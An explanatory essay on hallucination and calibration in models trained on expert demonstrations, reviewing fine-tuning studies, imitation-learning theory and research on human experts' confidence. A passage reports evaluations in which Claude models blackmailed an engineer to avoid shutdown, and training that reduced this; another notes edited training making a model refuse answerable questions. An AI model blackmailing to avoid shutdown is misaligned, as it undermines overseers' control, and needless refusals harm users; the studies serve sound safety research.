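*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation, which is that new facts interfere with old ones stored in a similar form. Kaplan and colleagues reproduced the effect in smaller open models, then taught them made-up facts about which country a place is in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes. After a million new facts, accuracy on real places had fallen by 39 percentage points with the realistic names and by at most 4 with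 the codes. If the models were learning a habit of answering without knowledge, both kinds of name should have done the same damage. At a smaller scale, the damage grew steadily as the names became more similar to those of real cities. Penalising a model for drifting from its earlier predictions reduced the drop in accuracy from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned the new facts.

This is good evidence against Schulman's mechanism as the main cause of the errors that Kaplan and colleagues measured, which were wrong answers to questions the model had previously answered correctly. Schulman was mostly concerned with questions to which the model never had the answer, and the evidence on those is more favourable to him. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model on multiple-choice questions in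 which the correct answer to the unfamiliar ones was always B or C. The model learned what answers to unfamiliar questions tend to look like, so the more unfamiliar the subject of a new question was, the closer the model came to splitting its probability evenly between B and C.

In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea on longer answers. Their training sets all contained 1,777 answers and 302 refusals, but differed in how many of the answers' factual claims the base model could already recall. They then asked each trained model for biographies of 500 people. The model whose training answers contained only familiar claims refused 214 times, compared with 13 when half the claims were unfamiliar and 4 when all were. The number of refusals in training was constant, so the answers must have caused the difference. The experiment used one small model,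 and the answers with only unfamiliar claims were also somewhat shorter, but the effect is large and in the direction Schulman predicted.

Initial training, like fine-tuning, can lead language models to make up facts. In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), models began to invent details about people who were not in their initial training data at the same time as they learned real facts about others.

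### Matching the demonstrations to the learner

One reply to Gao is to give the learner the expert's observations. If the clone had the results of the surgeon's examination, it would operate on the right 30 patients, and its confidence would be justified. Ortega and colleagues agree that the delusion is negligible when the learner's observations are informative enough. The history of a case can also help. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) uses earlier events in a record to infer some of what the expert knew. Similarly, a temperature that rises through the night could help a clone infer part of what the surgeon's examination would have found.

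Sharing the expert's information works best where it is already in digital form, as it is for a radiologist reading a scan. Gao thinks it is impractical in other settings, because people take in a lot of information that they never record. The 2025 paper also covers influences that neither the expert nor the learner observes, which create misleading patterns in the data. Sharing the expert's information would not remove these patterns or make up for a difference in reasoning ability.

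The alternative is to remove from the demonstrations any claims the learner can't support. Becker and colleagues had a stronger language model split each training answer into separate claims and write five questions about each. They kept a claim only if the base model's answers to these questions were consistent enough with it. Training on the edited answers raised the share of supported claims in the model's biographies from 36% to 56%. But the model refused to write biographies for half of the people, and the total number of supported claims fell by about half. Most of the improvement came from caution, and the model also refused more answerable questions.

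Gekhman and colleagues replaced the training answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". Of every 100 test questions, the ordinary fine-tuned model answered about 39 correctly and 61 incorrectly after long training. The model trained with the replacements answered about 34 correctly and 21 incorrectly, and said "I don't know" to about 44. It gave slightly fewer correct answers but about two-thirds fewer wrong ones, which is a good tradeoff in medicine and most other fields where mistakes have serious consequences.

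However, the labels have to be on the right questions. When Kang and colleagues put the same number of "I don't know" labels on randomly chosen questions, the model gave that answer about as often on familiar subjects as on unfamiliar ones. Scoring a model's answers can also teach it to abstain, if the scoring penalises abstaining less than errors. In the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala argues that the later stages of training often penalise both equally, which encourages guessing.

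To put the labels in the right place, someone has to check the model's answers. Gekhman and colleagues ran their model more than 15 million times and compared its answers with the correct ones. Becker and colleagues used human-written answers as their reference, which is reasonable for trivia and biographies, where those answers are mostly true. But when demonstrations come without outcomes, the model's answers can be checked only against the expert's judgement. This check would show where the model fails to reproduce the expert, and "I don't know" would be a useful answer in those cases. But a model that reproduced all 100 diagnoses of the expert who was "90% sure" would pass every check, and would never learn to answer "I don't know" for the 30 that are wrong.

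## The view that the missing ingredient is the expert's reasons

Suppose a doctor sends home a 30-year-old with chest pain. Her reason may have been the patient's age or the normal heart tracing. If nearly all the young patients in her records also had normal tracings, a clone can predict her decisions equally well from age or from the tracing. But if a young patient arrives with an abnormal tracing, a clone that relies on age will send the patient home, while the doctor would have ordered more tests.

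Outcome feedback could correct the clone, but only after some patients like this one had been harmed. The third view is attractive mainly because a learner that knew the doctor's reason could treat the first such patient correctly without seeing any outcomes. Different judgements can lead to the same action, but a learner that can work out which judgement the expert made can apply it to cases nobody demonstrated. Some researchers try to infer the expert's standard for a good answer, while others try to reconstruct the reasoning that leads to the answer.

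### Learning what counts as a good answer

Joshi and colleagues study the first approach mathematically. A learner receives questions, each with one answer from an expert, and then has to answer new questions of the same kind. Each question may have many correct answers, as a mathematics problem has many valid written solutions. A reward function r(x, y) is 1 if y is a correct answer to question x and 0 otherwise. The learner never sees this function but must answer correctly about as often as the expert does.

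The guarantee for cloning with log loss assumes that the expert belongs to a limited set of candidate experts. Joshi and colleagues instead assume that the standard of correctness belongs to a limited set of candidate standards, and they let the expert choose among correct answers in any way. For mathematics problems, this means modelling what makes a solution valid rather than how particular students write.

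The two assumptions can differ enormously. Suppose there are 100 questions with two correct answers each. There is only one standard to learn, but on each question an expert might always give the first answer, always give the second, or alternate evenly between them, which makes 3¹⁰⁰ (about 5 × 10⁴⁷) possible experts. A clone has to learn which of these experts it is copying, even though all of them always answer correctly.

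Maximum likelihood can fail when only the standard is simple. In one of their examples, the answer to every question is 0 or 1. A strict standard accepts only 0, and a lenient one accepts both. The strict standard is the true one, so the expert always answers 0. A model that answers 0 to every training question and 1 to every other question has zero log loss on the training data. A model that always answers 0 has the same loss, so maximum likelihood doesn't favor the better model. If new questions rarely repeat old ones, the first model will get almost all of them wrong. A real neural network would probably keep answering 0, because networks tend to continue simple patterns. The theorem shows only that the objective doesn't guarantee this, not that cloning usually fails.

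The problem remains even if the learner considers fewer candidate experts. Suppose it assumes that experts choose evenly among all the correct answers. One standard accepts 11 answers, another accepts 10, and the expert always gives the only answer that both accept. Under the learner's assumption, this answer has probability 1/11 if the first standard is true and 1/10 if the second is, so maximum likelihood picks the second. If the first standard is true, the resulting model is right one time in ten, however many demonstrations it gets.

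Joshi and colleagues propose a learner that chooses its answers by a weighted vote over all the candidate standards. Each standard starts with a weight of 1. The learner gives the answer with the most weight behind it, then sees the expert's answer. A standard's weight drops to zero if it rejects the expert's answer, doubles if it accepts the expert's answer but rejects the learner's, and stays the same if it accepts both.

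Here is a small example with four possible standards for treating an infection. Standard 1 is the true one.

| Standard | Accepts for patient 1 | Weight afterwards | Accepts for patient 2 | Weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drug A | 2 | Drug C | 2 |
| 2 | Drug B | 0 | Drug D | 0 |
| 3 | Drug B | 0 | Drug D | 0 |
| 4 | Drug A or B | 1 | Drug D | 0 |

For patient 1, drug B has three votes and drug A has two, so the learner prescribes B. The expert prescribes A, which eliminates standards 2 and 3 and doubles standard 1. For patient 2, drug C wins by two votes to one. The expert also prescribes C, which eliminates standard 4.

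When the learner updates the weights after patient 1, it can't yet tell whether drug B was wrong. The expert's choice of drug A fits both standard 1, under which B was wrong, and standard 4, under which B was acceptable. The learner doubles the weight on standard 1 in case B was a mistake.

This is enough to limit the number of mistakes. The learner's answer always has at least as much weight behind it as the expert's, so doubling never adds more weight than elimination removes, and the total never rises above its starting value |R|. The true standard is never eliminated, and it doubles with every mistake. After M mistakes its weight is therefore 2ᴹ, which can't exceed |R|, so

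M ≤ log₂|R|

With a million candidate standards, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes. A simple vote without the doubling can lead to almost 500,000. If the learner may offer three answers and only one needs to be right, as with a shortlist of diagnoses, a similar method makes at most 9 mistakes. These limits hold for any sequence of cases, even when new cases are unlike earlier ones, as long as the expert gives a correct answer after each case.

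Usually the learner has a fixed set of m demonstrations and gets no help afterwards. It then goes through the set once, and answers each new question with the weights it had at a randomly chosen point. If the expert is always correct, the learner's error rate is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

(16 log|R| + 12 log(2/δ)) / m

For a million standards, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 5%, this is 2.7%. It doesn't matter how many correct answers each question has.

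If the expert sometimes errs, the learner adjusts the weights more gently and the guarantee becomes weaker. This guarantee, like the one for cloning, compares the learner with the expert rather than with the truth, so the method does not identify the expert's mistakes.

The weights depend on the learner's own guesses, so they aren't a reliable measure of confidence. If it had guessed drug A for patient 1, standards 1 and 4 would have ended up with equal weights on the same evidence. Joshi and colleagues think a model should convey its uncertainty where there is no consensus, but their learner produces only answers. The method is also purely theoretical so far. It stores a weight for every candidate standard, and a neural network has far too many possible settings for that.

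### Separating goals from mistakes

This learner never recovers the expert's standard, which Joshi and colleagues consider impossible from demonstrations alone. Inverse reinforcement learning, an older field, tries to infer a person's aim from their actions. A learner that knew the aim could pursue it in unfamiliar surroundings, and might do so better than the person it observed. But Sun and van der Schaar warn that a learner with only a fixed set of demonstrations can't try actions missing from the set, which limits how far it can improve on what it saw.

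A more basic objection comes from Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and includes all the person's biases and errors. The observed behaviour is p(R). Even a learner that predicted this behaviour perfectly could not determine how to divide it into wants and errors.

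A doctor may prescribe antibiotics for colds because she wants her patients to recover quickly and wrongly believes that antibiotics help, or because she wants them to be satisfied and knows that a prescription pleases them. Her prescriptions are the same either way. A learner that accepts the first explanation should stop prescribing antibiotics for colds, while one that accepts the second should continue.

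When several explanations fit equally well, people usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and they show that this favours absurd ones. One is that the doctor wants nothing and acts from fixed habit. Another is that she wants to do exactly what she does, and does it perfectly. Both are about as short as an explanation can be, because they need little more than a description of her behaviour. A realistic account is probably longer, since it must specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. Any realistic account also has an opposite of almost the same length, in which the doctor wants her patients to stay ill and is bad at achieving it.

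The same ambiguity affects stated confidence. A doctor who is right 70% of the time when she writes "90% sure" may be overconfident, or she may be only 70% sure and write 90% to reassure the patient.

Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility that the task can be done. People often agree about when somebody else is being irrational, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity, and a learner could use such assumptions too. They mention an early method that begins by treating people as roughly rational, then adapts to fit their systematic mistakes. Their argument has gaps. How simple an explanation is depends on the programming language used to write it, and they can't say exactly which languages are reasonable. They also conjecture that realistic accounts are long, but support this only with informal arguments.

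The voting learner suggests another reply, that one can answer as well as an expert without knowing what the expert wants. But it assumes a short list of standards and an expert who is usually right, and the demonstrations can't supply these assumptions either. The objection matters less where the goal is clear. Nearly everyone agrees that a diagnosis should be correct, for example, so the remaining problem is to find the expert's mistakes, which outcomes show directly.

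One could also ask the doctor for her reasons. Her answer is itself behaviour that needs interpreting, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's accounts of their own values change with the order of the questions. But her answer would still rule out many of the absurd explanations.

### Reconstructing the reasoning behind an action

Many experts leave no explanations. *LeAct* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tries to reconstruct the missing reasoning from the actions alone. Most of its experts were programs that play games almost perfectly but produce no words. The idea goes back to STaR (2022), in which a language model writes its own reasoning and trains on the reasoning that leads to the right answer. *LeAct* replaces this right-or-wrong test with a measure of how much the reasoning helps to predict the expert's actions.

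In each situation, the language model receives a rough description of what the expert does and writes eight explanations for it. The description leaves out the exact probabilities so that the model can't copy them. In one poker example, the player holds a seven, the table shows a three, and the opponent has just bet. The description is "Fold often; call sometimes; raise never".

Each explanation z then gets a score for the expert's action y:

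Δ = log p(y|x, z) − log p(y|x)

The first term uses the model's probability for the expert's action after reading the explanation. The second uses its probability without the explanation, estimated from four of the model's own attempts to reason about the situation. If an explanation raises the probability from 20% to 60%, Δ is log 3, or about 1.1. When the expert mixes several actions, the score is averaged over them. The expert's strategy is easier to predict after an explanation which notes that the seven doesn't match the three and the opponent's bet suggests a strong hand. An explanation that merely repeats the strategy scores about zero or less.

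The two best explanations with positive scores become training data. The model learns to write the explanation and then give the expert's exact probabilities. The improved model then writes new explanations, and the process repeats for up to three rounds. The test gets harder each round, because a better model predicts more of the expert's actions without help.

The derivation of this score includes a second factor, which compares how likely the model was to write the explanation with and without seeing the expert's action. Yang and colleagues left this factor out because it is difficult to compute. The omission could matter, since an explanation the model can produce only after seeing the expert's action may not help it decide a new case.

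They compared LeAct with two other ways of training the same model, which has 8 billion parameters. One was plain cloning, with no written reasoning. The other was expert iteration, in which the model reasons before seeing the expert's action and then trains on the attempts that came closest to it. The table shows how much a perfect opponent could gain against each trained model in situations that were available for training. Zero is perfect play. (The three-player game uses a related measure.)

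| Game | Situations | Plain cloning | Expert iteration | LeAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified poker, small | 4,032 | 0.003 | 0.087 | 0.016 |
| Simplified poker, medium | 47,040 | 0.024 | 0.319 | 0.037 |
| Simplified poker, large | 79,872 | 0.498 | 0.501 | 0.092 |
| Liar's Dice | 24,576 | 0.018 | 0.156 | 0.002 |
| Three-player poker | 13,878 | 0.773 | 0.473 | 0.005 |

Plain cloning did better than LeAct in the smallest poker game, where Yang and colleagues think the model could simply memorise the strategy. The two did about equally well in the medium poker game, and LeAct was clearly better in the other three games.

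New situations are a better test of the third view. In one experiment, the models were trained on poker hands with the cards 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, then played with 3, 5, 7, 9 and jack. LeAct's error was 0.72, compared with 2.11 for plain cloning and 2.07 for expert iteration. Its error was still much higher than on familiar cards, and Yang and colleagues don't regard the result as clean transfer. In a much bigger poker game, with about a billion situations, LeAct stayed closest to the expert's probabilities in 20,000 situations left out of training. It also beat the clone over 50,000 hands, by 0.06 of the larger compulsory bet per hand.

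The method depended on choosing the right explanations. In Liar's Dice, a model trained without the scoring step had an error of 0.439, compared with 0.002 for the full method.

These results don't isolate the benefit of having reasoning at all. The model was initially too weak to explain the games, so it started from explanations written by leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Expert iteration started from the same explanations but plain cloning didn't, and Yang and colleagues caution that the clone is not directly comparable. The fairest comparison is therefore between two methods that both use reasoning but choose it differently.

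The game-playing experts also supply a probability for every possible action, whereas a human doctor makes one decision. In the only experiment with experts that gave single actions, a simulated robot arm stacked blocks and the demonstrations came from other language models. On 20 tasks that none of the demonstrating models had solved, LeAct placed 58% of the blocks correctly, compared with 40% for plain cloning and 48% for the model before the extra training. But on 26 tasks with successful demonstrations, LeAct's average attempt placed 35% correctly, compared with 54% before the extra training. LeAct scored higher on those tasks only when the best of 64 attempts at each task was counted.

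Matching a poker program's probabilities also isn't calibration. A program might bluff 30% of the time so that opponents can't predict its play, but that 30% isn't a level of confidence that anything is true.

Perhaps the biggest concern for human judgement is that Δ rewards explanations of whatever the expert did, right or wrong. The poker programs make very few mistakes, so this hardly affected the experiments. But suppose a doctor diagnoses indigestion in a patient who is having a heart attack. The explanation "the pain began after a meal" makes that diagnosis more predictable, while "the pain spreads to the left arm" makes it less predictable. LeAct would train on the first explanation and discard the second, so the model would learn both the doctor's mistake and a convincing argument for it.

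### Training with and without stated reasons

Training one model on good behaviour alone and another on the same behaviour with reasons would test the view more directly. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) came close to doing this in *Teaching Claude Why*, a study at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. They used fictional scenarios in which a model can reach its goal by doing something seriously wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer who plans to shut it down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests.

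They first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an AI system declining to misbehave in similar scenarios, which reduced the rate only to 15%. Then they generated new examples with extra instructions, such as to think carefully about the system's role and to respect established rules, and removed the instructions before training. The system still declined to misbehave in these examples, and its responses now discussed why the unethical option was wrong. Training on them reduced the rate to about 3%. They repeated some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 examples in each set and got similar results.

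The reasons also carried over to a different kind of situation. In another data set, the user faced the ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. Training on this set worked as well as the best training on the test-like scenarios, with about one twenty-eighth as much text. As the last step in preparing the set, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should think and behave. Without that step, the model misbehaved in 19% of tests instead of about 1%.

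This is the best evidence for the third view so far, but the extra instructions changed more than the reasons. They also made the responses more open about uncertainty and more likely to raise objections through proper channels. The plain examples came from a Claude model with no special instructions, so they may not have taught Sonnet 4 much that was new. The experiment also measured misconduct where the right choice was fairly clear, which is a different problem from estimating the chance that a patient has cancer.

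Kutasov and colleagues also tried teaching the standard directly. They trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well, and the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. Many of the stories described the characters' thoughts as well as their actions, but the team isn't sure this was necessary. Any stories about kind and ethical AI systems might have worked.

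Evidence from robotics supports this view more weakly. In *R³* (2026), robots that reasoned in words performed as well as or better than robots trained to imitate demonstrations from instructions alone, and their main advantage was on unfamiliar tasks. But the reasoning robots also went through reinforcement learning, which produced substantial gains by itself, so it is hard to say how much the reasoning contributed.

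In both *LeAct* and *Teaching Claude Why*, language models wrote the reasons. Recording human experts as they think aloud could give the learner some of the hidden information as well as the reasons. For example, a surgeon who explained her decision during the examination would probably mention the tenderness she had just felt. Neither experiment tests how much this would help.

### Real reasons and accurate confidence

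An explanation can be convincing even if it played no part in the decision. Yang and colleagues designed their scoring step to filter out such rationalisations, but they can still occur in other ways. In one unsuccessful version of LeAct, 94% of the explanations just restated the expert's probabilities instead of analysing the hand.

One way to check a stated reason is to change the factor it mentions and see whether the decision changes. This is hard with a doctor's past decisions but easy with a language model. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) describes a model that learned to explain how it responds to hints in multiple-choice questions. The researchers also trained it to answer a set of nonsense questions in particular ways, without explanations for those answers. Its explanations matched its new behaviour better than they matched the original model's. This suggests that a model can learn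 to describe its own behaviour accurately, though not that it can identify a human expert's reasons.

For some purposes, the reasons a model learns from don't have to be the ones the expert used. A poker program calculates its strategy numerically, without interpreting an opponent's bets, yet explanations that interpret those bets helped LeAct's model play with cards it hadn't been trained on. A reason is useful in new cases if it leads to the right decisions there, and only an independent check of those decisions can establish that.

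Even an expert's real and correct reasons may give a learner little information about how confident to be. Suppose 10% of patients with a certain complaint have a blood clot, and two doctors agree that a swollen leg makes a clot more likely. The first believes swelling is three times as common in patients with a clot as in patients without one, and the second believes it is ten times as common. The odds of a clot start at 1 to 9, so for a patient with a swollen leg the first doctor reaches odds of 3 to 9, or a probability of 25%, and the second reaches 10 to 9, or 53%. Both might write "swollen leg, possible clot" in the notes, and a learner could understand this reason perfectly and still not know which probability is right.

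None of the experiments described here measured calibration. Joshi and colleagues prove results about accuracy. Yang and colleagues measured how well their models played and how closely they matched the expert, and Kutasov and colleagues counted misconduct. The most relevant evidence is still that Nakkiran and colleagues found base models to be underconfident when they reasoned in writing, which suggests that a model can reason well and still be poorly calibrated.

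Reasons can still help a learner recognise when to be less confident. If the doctor sent her young patient home because the heart tracing was normal, a learner given that reason can detect that it doesn't apply to a patient who hasn't had a tracing. It could then order one or hand the case to a person. A clone that relied on age would not flag a young patient without a tracing as unusual.

An expert's explanation can also include a frequency, for example that one in four patients with a swollen leg has a clot. A learner could use that number without seeing any outcomes. But the number is only reliable if somebody followed up enough of these patients and counted how many had clots.

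## Where human professionals get their calibration

Some human professionals know very well how far to trust their own judgement, while others with just as much experience don't. If the well-calibrated ones learned this by seeing how their judgements turned out, a clone trained without outcome feedback lacks the experience that taught them. But if they learned it by watching and listening to senior colleagues, a clone might learn it in much the same way.

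### Two conditions for skilled judgement

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) set out when a professional's intuition deserves trust. The two psychologists had expected to disagree. Klein had spent much of his career studying experts who decide well under pressure, such as fire crew commanders, while Kahneman was known for showing how often intuitive judgements are wrong. They nevertheless agreed on two conditions.

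One condition is that the situation must offer valid cues, meaning signs with a stable relationship to what happens next. A burning building probably gives some warning before it collapses, and a newborn baby shows subtle signs of infection before the obvious ones. Public information offers no such cues to the future price of a share, because the price already reflects that information. The other condition is an adequate opportunity to learn the cues, through prolonged practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

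The practice has to be prolonged because a short run of results can mislead. An expert who writes "90% sure" but is right 70% of the time has about a 15% chance of getting nine or more of the next ten such diagnoses right, which would look like good calibration. An expert who really is right 90% of the time has about a 7% chance of getting seven or fewer right. Ten results are too few to tell the two apart reliably, but a hundred are almost always enough.

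Kahneman and Klein write mainly about accuracy, and they are pessimistic about confidence. They argue that confidence often depends on how well the evidence fits together rather than on its quality, and that correct and incorrect hunches feel the same. Someone without feedback therefore has no internal way to tell which of their hunches are correct.

Even feedback may not be enough to calibrate professionals. While serving in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but his sense of understanding each candidate was as strong as before.

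### Professions with good and bad calibration

Weather forecasters are the standard example of good calibration. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, cite research from 1977 in which it rained 90% of the time when forecasters gave a 90% chance of rain. In most studies of other people, those who are 90% confident are right about 70% of the time.

Larrick and Feiler attribute the forecasters' success partly to their feedback. A forecaster studies the air pressure and wind, states a probability of rain, and finds out within a day whether it rained. Forecasters do this every day for years, using the same definition of rain. Experienced bridge players, whom Gideon Keren studied in 1987, also get quick feedback, because they learn the result of a hand within minutes. They were almost perfectly calibrated too, as were people who bet on horses.

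These comparisons don't prove that seeing results causes good calibration. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976) reviewed the early research in *Calibration of Probabilities* and found that most people other than weather forecasters were poorly calibrated, usually because they were overconfident. In one common test, people gave ranges meant to contain the true value 98% of the time, but the true value fell outside the range in 20% to 50% of cases. Weather forecasters seemed to avoid this error when predicting temperatures, but Lichtenstein and colleagues couldn't say whether the reason was training, experience, special instructions or something about temperatures. Forecasters also have historical patterns and models to work from, and they state probabilities every day, which few other professionals do.

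Doctors see many results too, but their estimates are much less accurate. *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, 1981) studied doctors treating outpatients with possible pneumonia. The doctors overestimated the probability of pneumonia, but they recognised which symptoms were most informative and appeared to account correctly for how common the disease was. They seem to have been better at ranking patients by risk than at estimating each patient's probability of pneumonia.

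In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021) found larger errors in a written survey of American primary care practitioners. They described patients to 553 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who estimated the probability of a disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. The table gives the median estimates, with the range supported by published research in brackets.

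| Disease | Before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 80% (25–42%) | 95% (46–65%) | 50% (10–19%) |
| Breast cancer | 5% (0.2–0.3%) | 50% (3–9%) | 5% (under 0.05%) |
| Reduced blood flow to the heart | 10% (1–4.4%) | 70% (2–11%) | 5% (0.4–2.5%) |
| Urinary tract infection | 20% (0–1%) | 80% (0–8.3%) | 5% (0–0.1%) |

Much of the respondents' error was in their estimates before the test. In the pneumonia case, they cut the odds to about a third after a negative X-ray, which is close to correct. But they started from a probability of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, and a third of those odds is still a probability of 57%. Someone who started from 33% and made the same adjustment would reach 14%. A learner could therefore copy the respondents' reading of a negative X-ray perfectly and still greatly overestimate the risk of pneumonia.

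More experience made little difference. The residents, who were still in specialist training, had typically practised for a year and a half, and the other respondents for 11 years. Before the X-ray, residents put the chance of pneumonia at 80%, and fully qualified doctors put it at 85%. The survey used written scenarios instead of real patients, and many respondents worked in academic hospitals, where serious disease is more common. These limitations probably explain some of the gap, but they seem unlikely to explain all of it.

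Training seems to help with some predictions. Berwick and Thibodeau (1983) asked 56 paediatricians at different stages of training to estimate the chance of a positive result for 392 chest X-rays and 595 throat cultures. Just under a third of each kind of test came back positive. With the X-rays, paediatricians further on in their training were better calibrated and better at discriminating between patients with and without pneumonia. With the throat cultures, neither skill improved consistently with training.

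An X-ray result often arrives while the doctor still remembers the patient clearly, whereas a throat culture takes a day or more to grow. The visible signs of a bacterial throat infection may also be too unreliable to learn from. Either explanation would fit Kahneman and Klein's conditions, and the study provides no way to distinguish them. Nor can it show that seeing results caused the improvement with X-rays, because training also includes a lot of teaching.

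### Experiments with feedback

Randomised experiments are better evidence about causes. In *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration*, Staal and colleagues (2023) assigned 125 interns at Dutch university hospitals to three groups and had them diagnose 20 chest X-rays. One group got no feedback, another learned whether each diagnosis was right, and the third also got an explanation of the correct diagnosis. All the interns then diagnosed ten more X-rays without feedback.

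Staal and colleagues measured how closely confidence matched accuracy using R², which is 0 when two quantities are unrelated and 1 when one perfectly predicts the other. It was 0.05 for interns who got no feedback, 0.12 for those who learned the results and 0.19 for those who also received explanations. Learning the results helped, and explanations seem to have helped further, which gives some support to the view that learners need reasons. But the match was weak in all three groups, and the test came straight after practice, so the benefit may not last. Staal and colleagues also couldn't tell whether the interns had become better at judging their own accuracy or only better at reading X-rays.

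A much larger set of experiments is less favourable to outcome feedback. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, combined the results of 78 papers, which covered 259 tasks and almost 320,000 judgements. In each task, people used several cues to predict something, such as whether a job candidate would succeed. In many of the tasks they could practise, and they received different kinds of help:

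- Outcome feedback gave them the correct answer after each prediction.
- Cognitive feedback described how they themselves were weighing the cues.
- Task information described how the cues were really related to the answer.

People generally improved with practice, but Karelaia and Hogarth found no evidence that outcome feedback or cognitive feedback helped, whereas task information did. People who received task information improved by 0.35 on average, compared with 0.28 for people who received no feedback, on a measure that adjusts for how unpredictable the task is and on which 1 is perfect. The groups started at different levels, so the finding depends on a statistical adjustment for that difference.

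Giving people the correct answers may not have helped because, in an uncertain task, a good judgement often has a bad result. If a cue points the right way 70% of the time, a person who uses it correctly will still be wrong three times out of ten. Someone who changes the rule after each of these errors will judge less consistently and may get worse. Karelaia and Hogarth cite earlier experiments in which outcome feedback helped with simple tasks but not with complex, uncertain ones.

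They measured accuracy by the correlation between people's judgements and the truth. Adding 20 points to every judgement changes neither this correlation nor R², so they couldn't have detected a reduction in general overconfidence, one of the main benefits to expect from outcome feedback. The practice sessions also averaged only about 100 trials, which a weather forecaster would complete in a few months.

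Task information, such as a frequency in an expert's explanation, is only reliable if somebody has counted outcomes. Karelaia and Hogarth's result therefore suggests that people learn more from a summary of many outcomes than from seeing them one at a time, not that outcomes are unnecessary. The survey by Morgan and colleagues contains a hint of the same thing. They judged respondents' starting estimates to be most accurate for heart disease, one of the few conditions for which doctors have well-tested risk calculators.

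### Why doctors overstate risk

Doctors' overestimates may be deliberate rather than a result of missing feedback. A missed case of pneumonia can kill, while an unnecessary course of antibiotics usually does much less harm, so doctors may lean towards the more serious diagnosis.

That is a good reason to treat more patients, but it doesn't justify overstating the probability. Suppose that failing to treat pneumonia is nine times as bad as treating a patient who doesn't have it. If the patient's probability of pneumonia is p, treatment is the better choice when

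9 × p > 1 × (1 − p)

which is true whenever p is above 10%. A doctor could therefore put the probability at 15%, say so honestly, and still prescribe antibiotics.

Christensen-Szalanski, in *Two Studies of Good Clinical Judgment*, found that most doctors appeared to act as though a patient had pneumonia when the probability was above some threshold, and as though the patient didn't when it was below. The threshold varied a lot from doctor to doctor, so a model trained only to imitate prescriptions can't distinguish a cautious doctor who treats a patient at a 15% chance of pneumonia from one who wrongly puts the same patient's chance at 60%.

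Fear of missing an illness, even unconscious fear, is unlikely to explain doctors' answers to one question in the survey by Morgan and colleagues. The question involved no patient and no named disease, so an answer that was too low could not have harmed anyone. It described a condition that affects one person in 1,000, and a test that detects every case but is also positive in 5% of healthy people. Among 1,000 people, the test will be positive for the one who is ill and for about 50 who are healthy, so a positive result means a 2% chance of disease, but the median answer was 95%.

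Morgan and colleagues suggest several other explanations. People tend to neglect how rare a disease is, and doctors may give too much weight to memorable cases, including ones in which they missed the diagnosis. Many doctors also don't think in probabilities. One respondent said that estimating the probability of disease "isn't how you do medicine". A percentage written by such a doctor may have little to do with how they decide, in which case a clone that learns to reproduce it will learn little about their real confidence.

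### When feedback misleads

The psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguishes between kind learning environments, where feedback is clear and prompt, and wicked ones, where it is late, ambiguous or distorted. His best-known example of a wicked environment, which Kahneman and Klein retell, is an early 20th-century doctor who often suspected that certain patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands between patients. Many then fell ill because he had infected them, and each new case seemed to confirm his intuition.

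Einhorn and Hogarth pointed out in *Confidence in Judgment* (1978) that managers learn how the people they hired perform, but not how the people they rejected would have performed. Suppose two managers each hire 100 of 200 applicants. Both believe that each person they hired has a 70% chance of success and that each person they rejected had a 20% chance.

| | Hired and succeeded | Hired and failed | Rejected, would have succeeded | Rejected, would have failed |
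|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager A | 70 | 30 | 20 | 80 |
| Manager B | 70 | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Visible to the manager? | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Manager A is a good judge of applicants and Manager B does no better than tossing a coin, but both see 70 of their 100 hires succeed. If Manager B had expected 95% of the hires to succeed, these results would have corrected that belief. They can't correct Manager B's belief about how many of the rejected applicants would have succeeded, which is wrong by 50 percentage points. This kind of feedback can make someone well calibrated about the people they choose without showing whether they are choosing the right people.

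Events after the decision can make the problem worse. If the company trains new employees well and 85 of Manager B's hires succeed instead of 70, Manager B may see this as evidence of excellent judgement in hiring.

Doctors can be misled in the same way by the patients they treat. In the survey by Morgan and colleagues, almost all respondents said they would prescribe antibiotics if an X-ray showed pneumonia, and 73% said they would even if it didn't. Suppose a doctor gives antibiotics to 100 patients, of whom 40 have pneumonia and 60 have a viral infection that clears up by itself. If 95 of them recover, the doctor may conclude that nearly all of them had pneumonia and that the antibiotics cured it. This could be one reason years of practice did so little to lower the estimates. Larrick and Feiler add that the patients who come back to a doctor are not typical of those the doctor treated.

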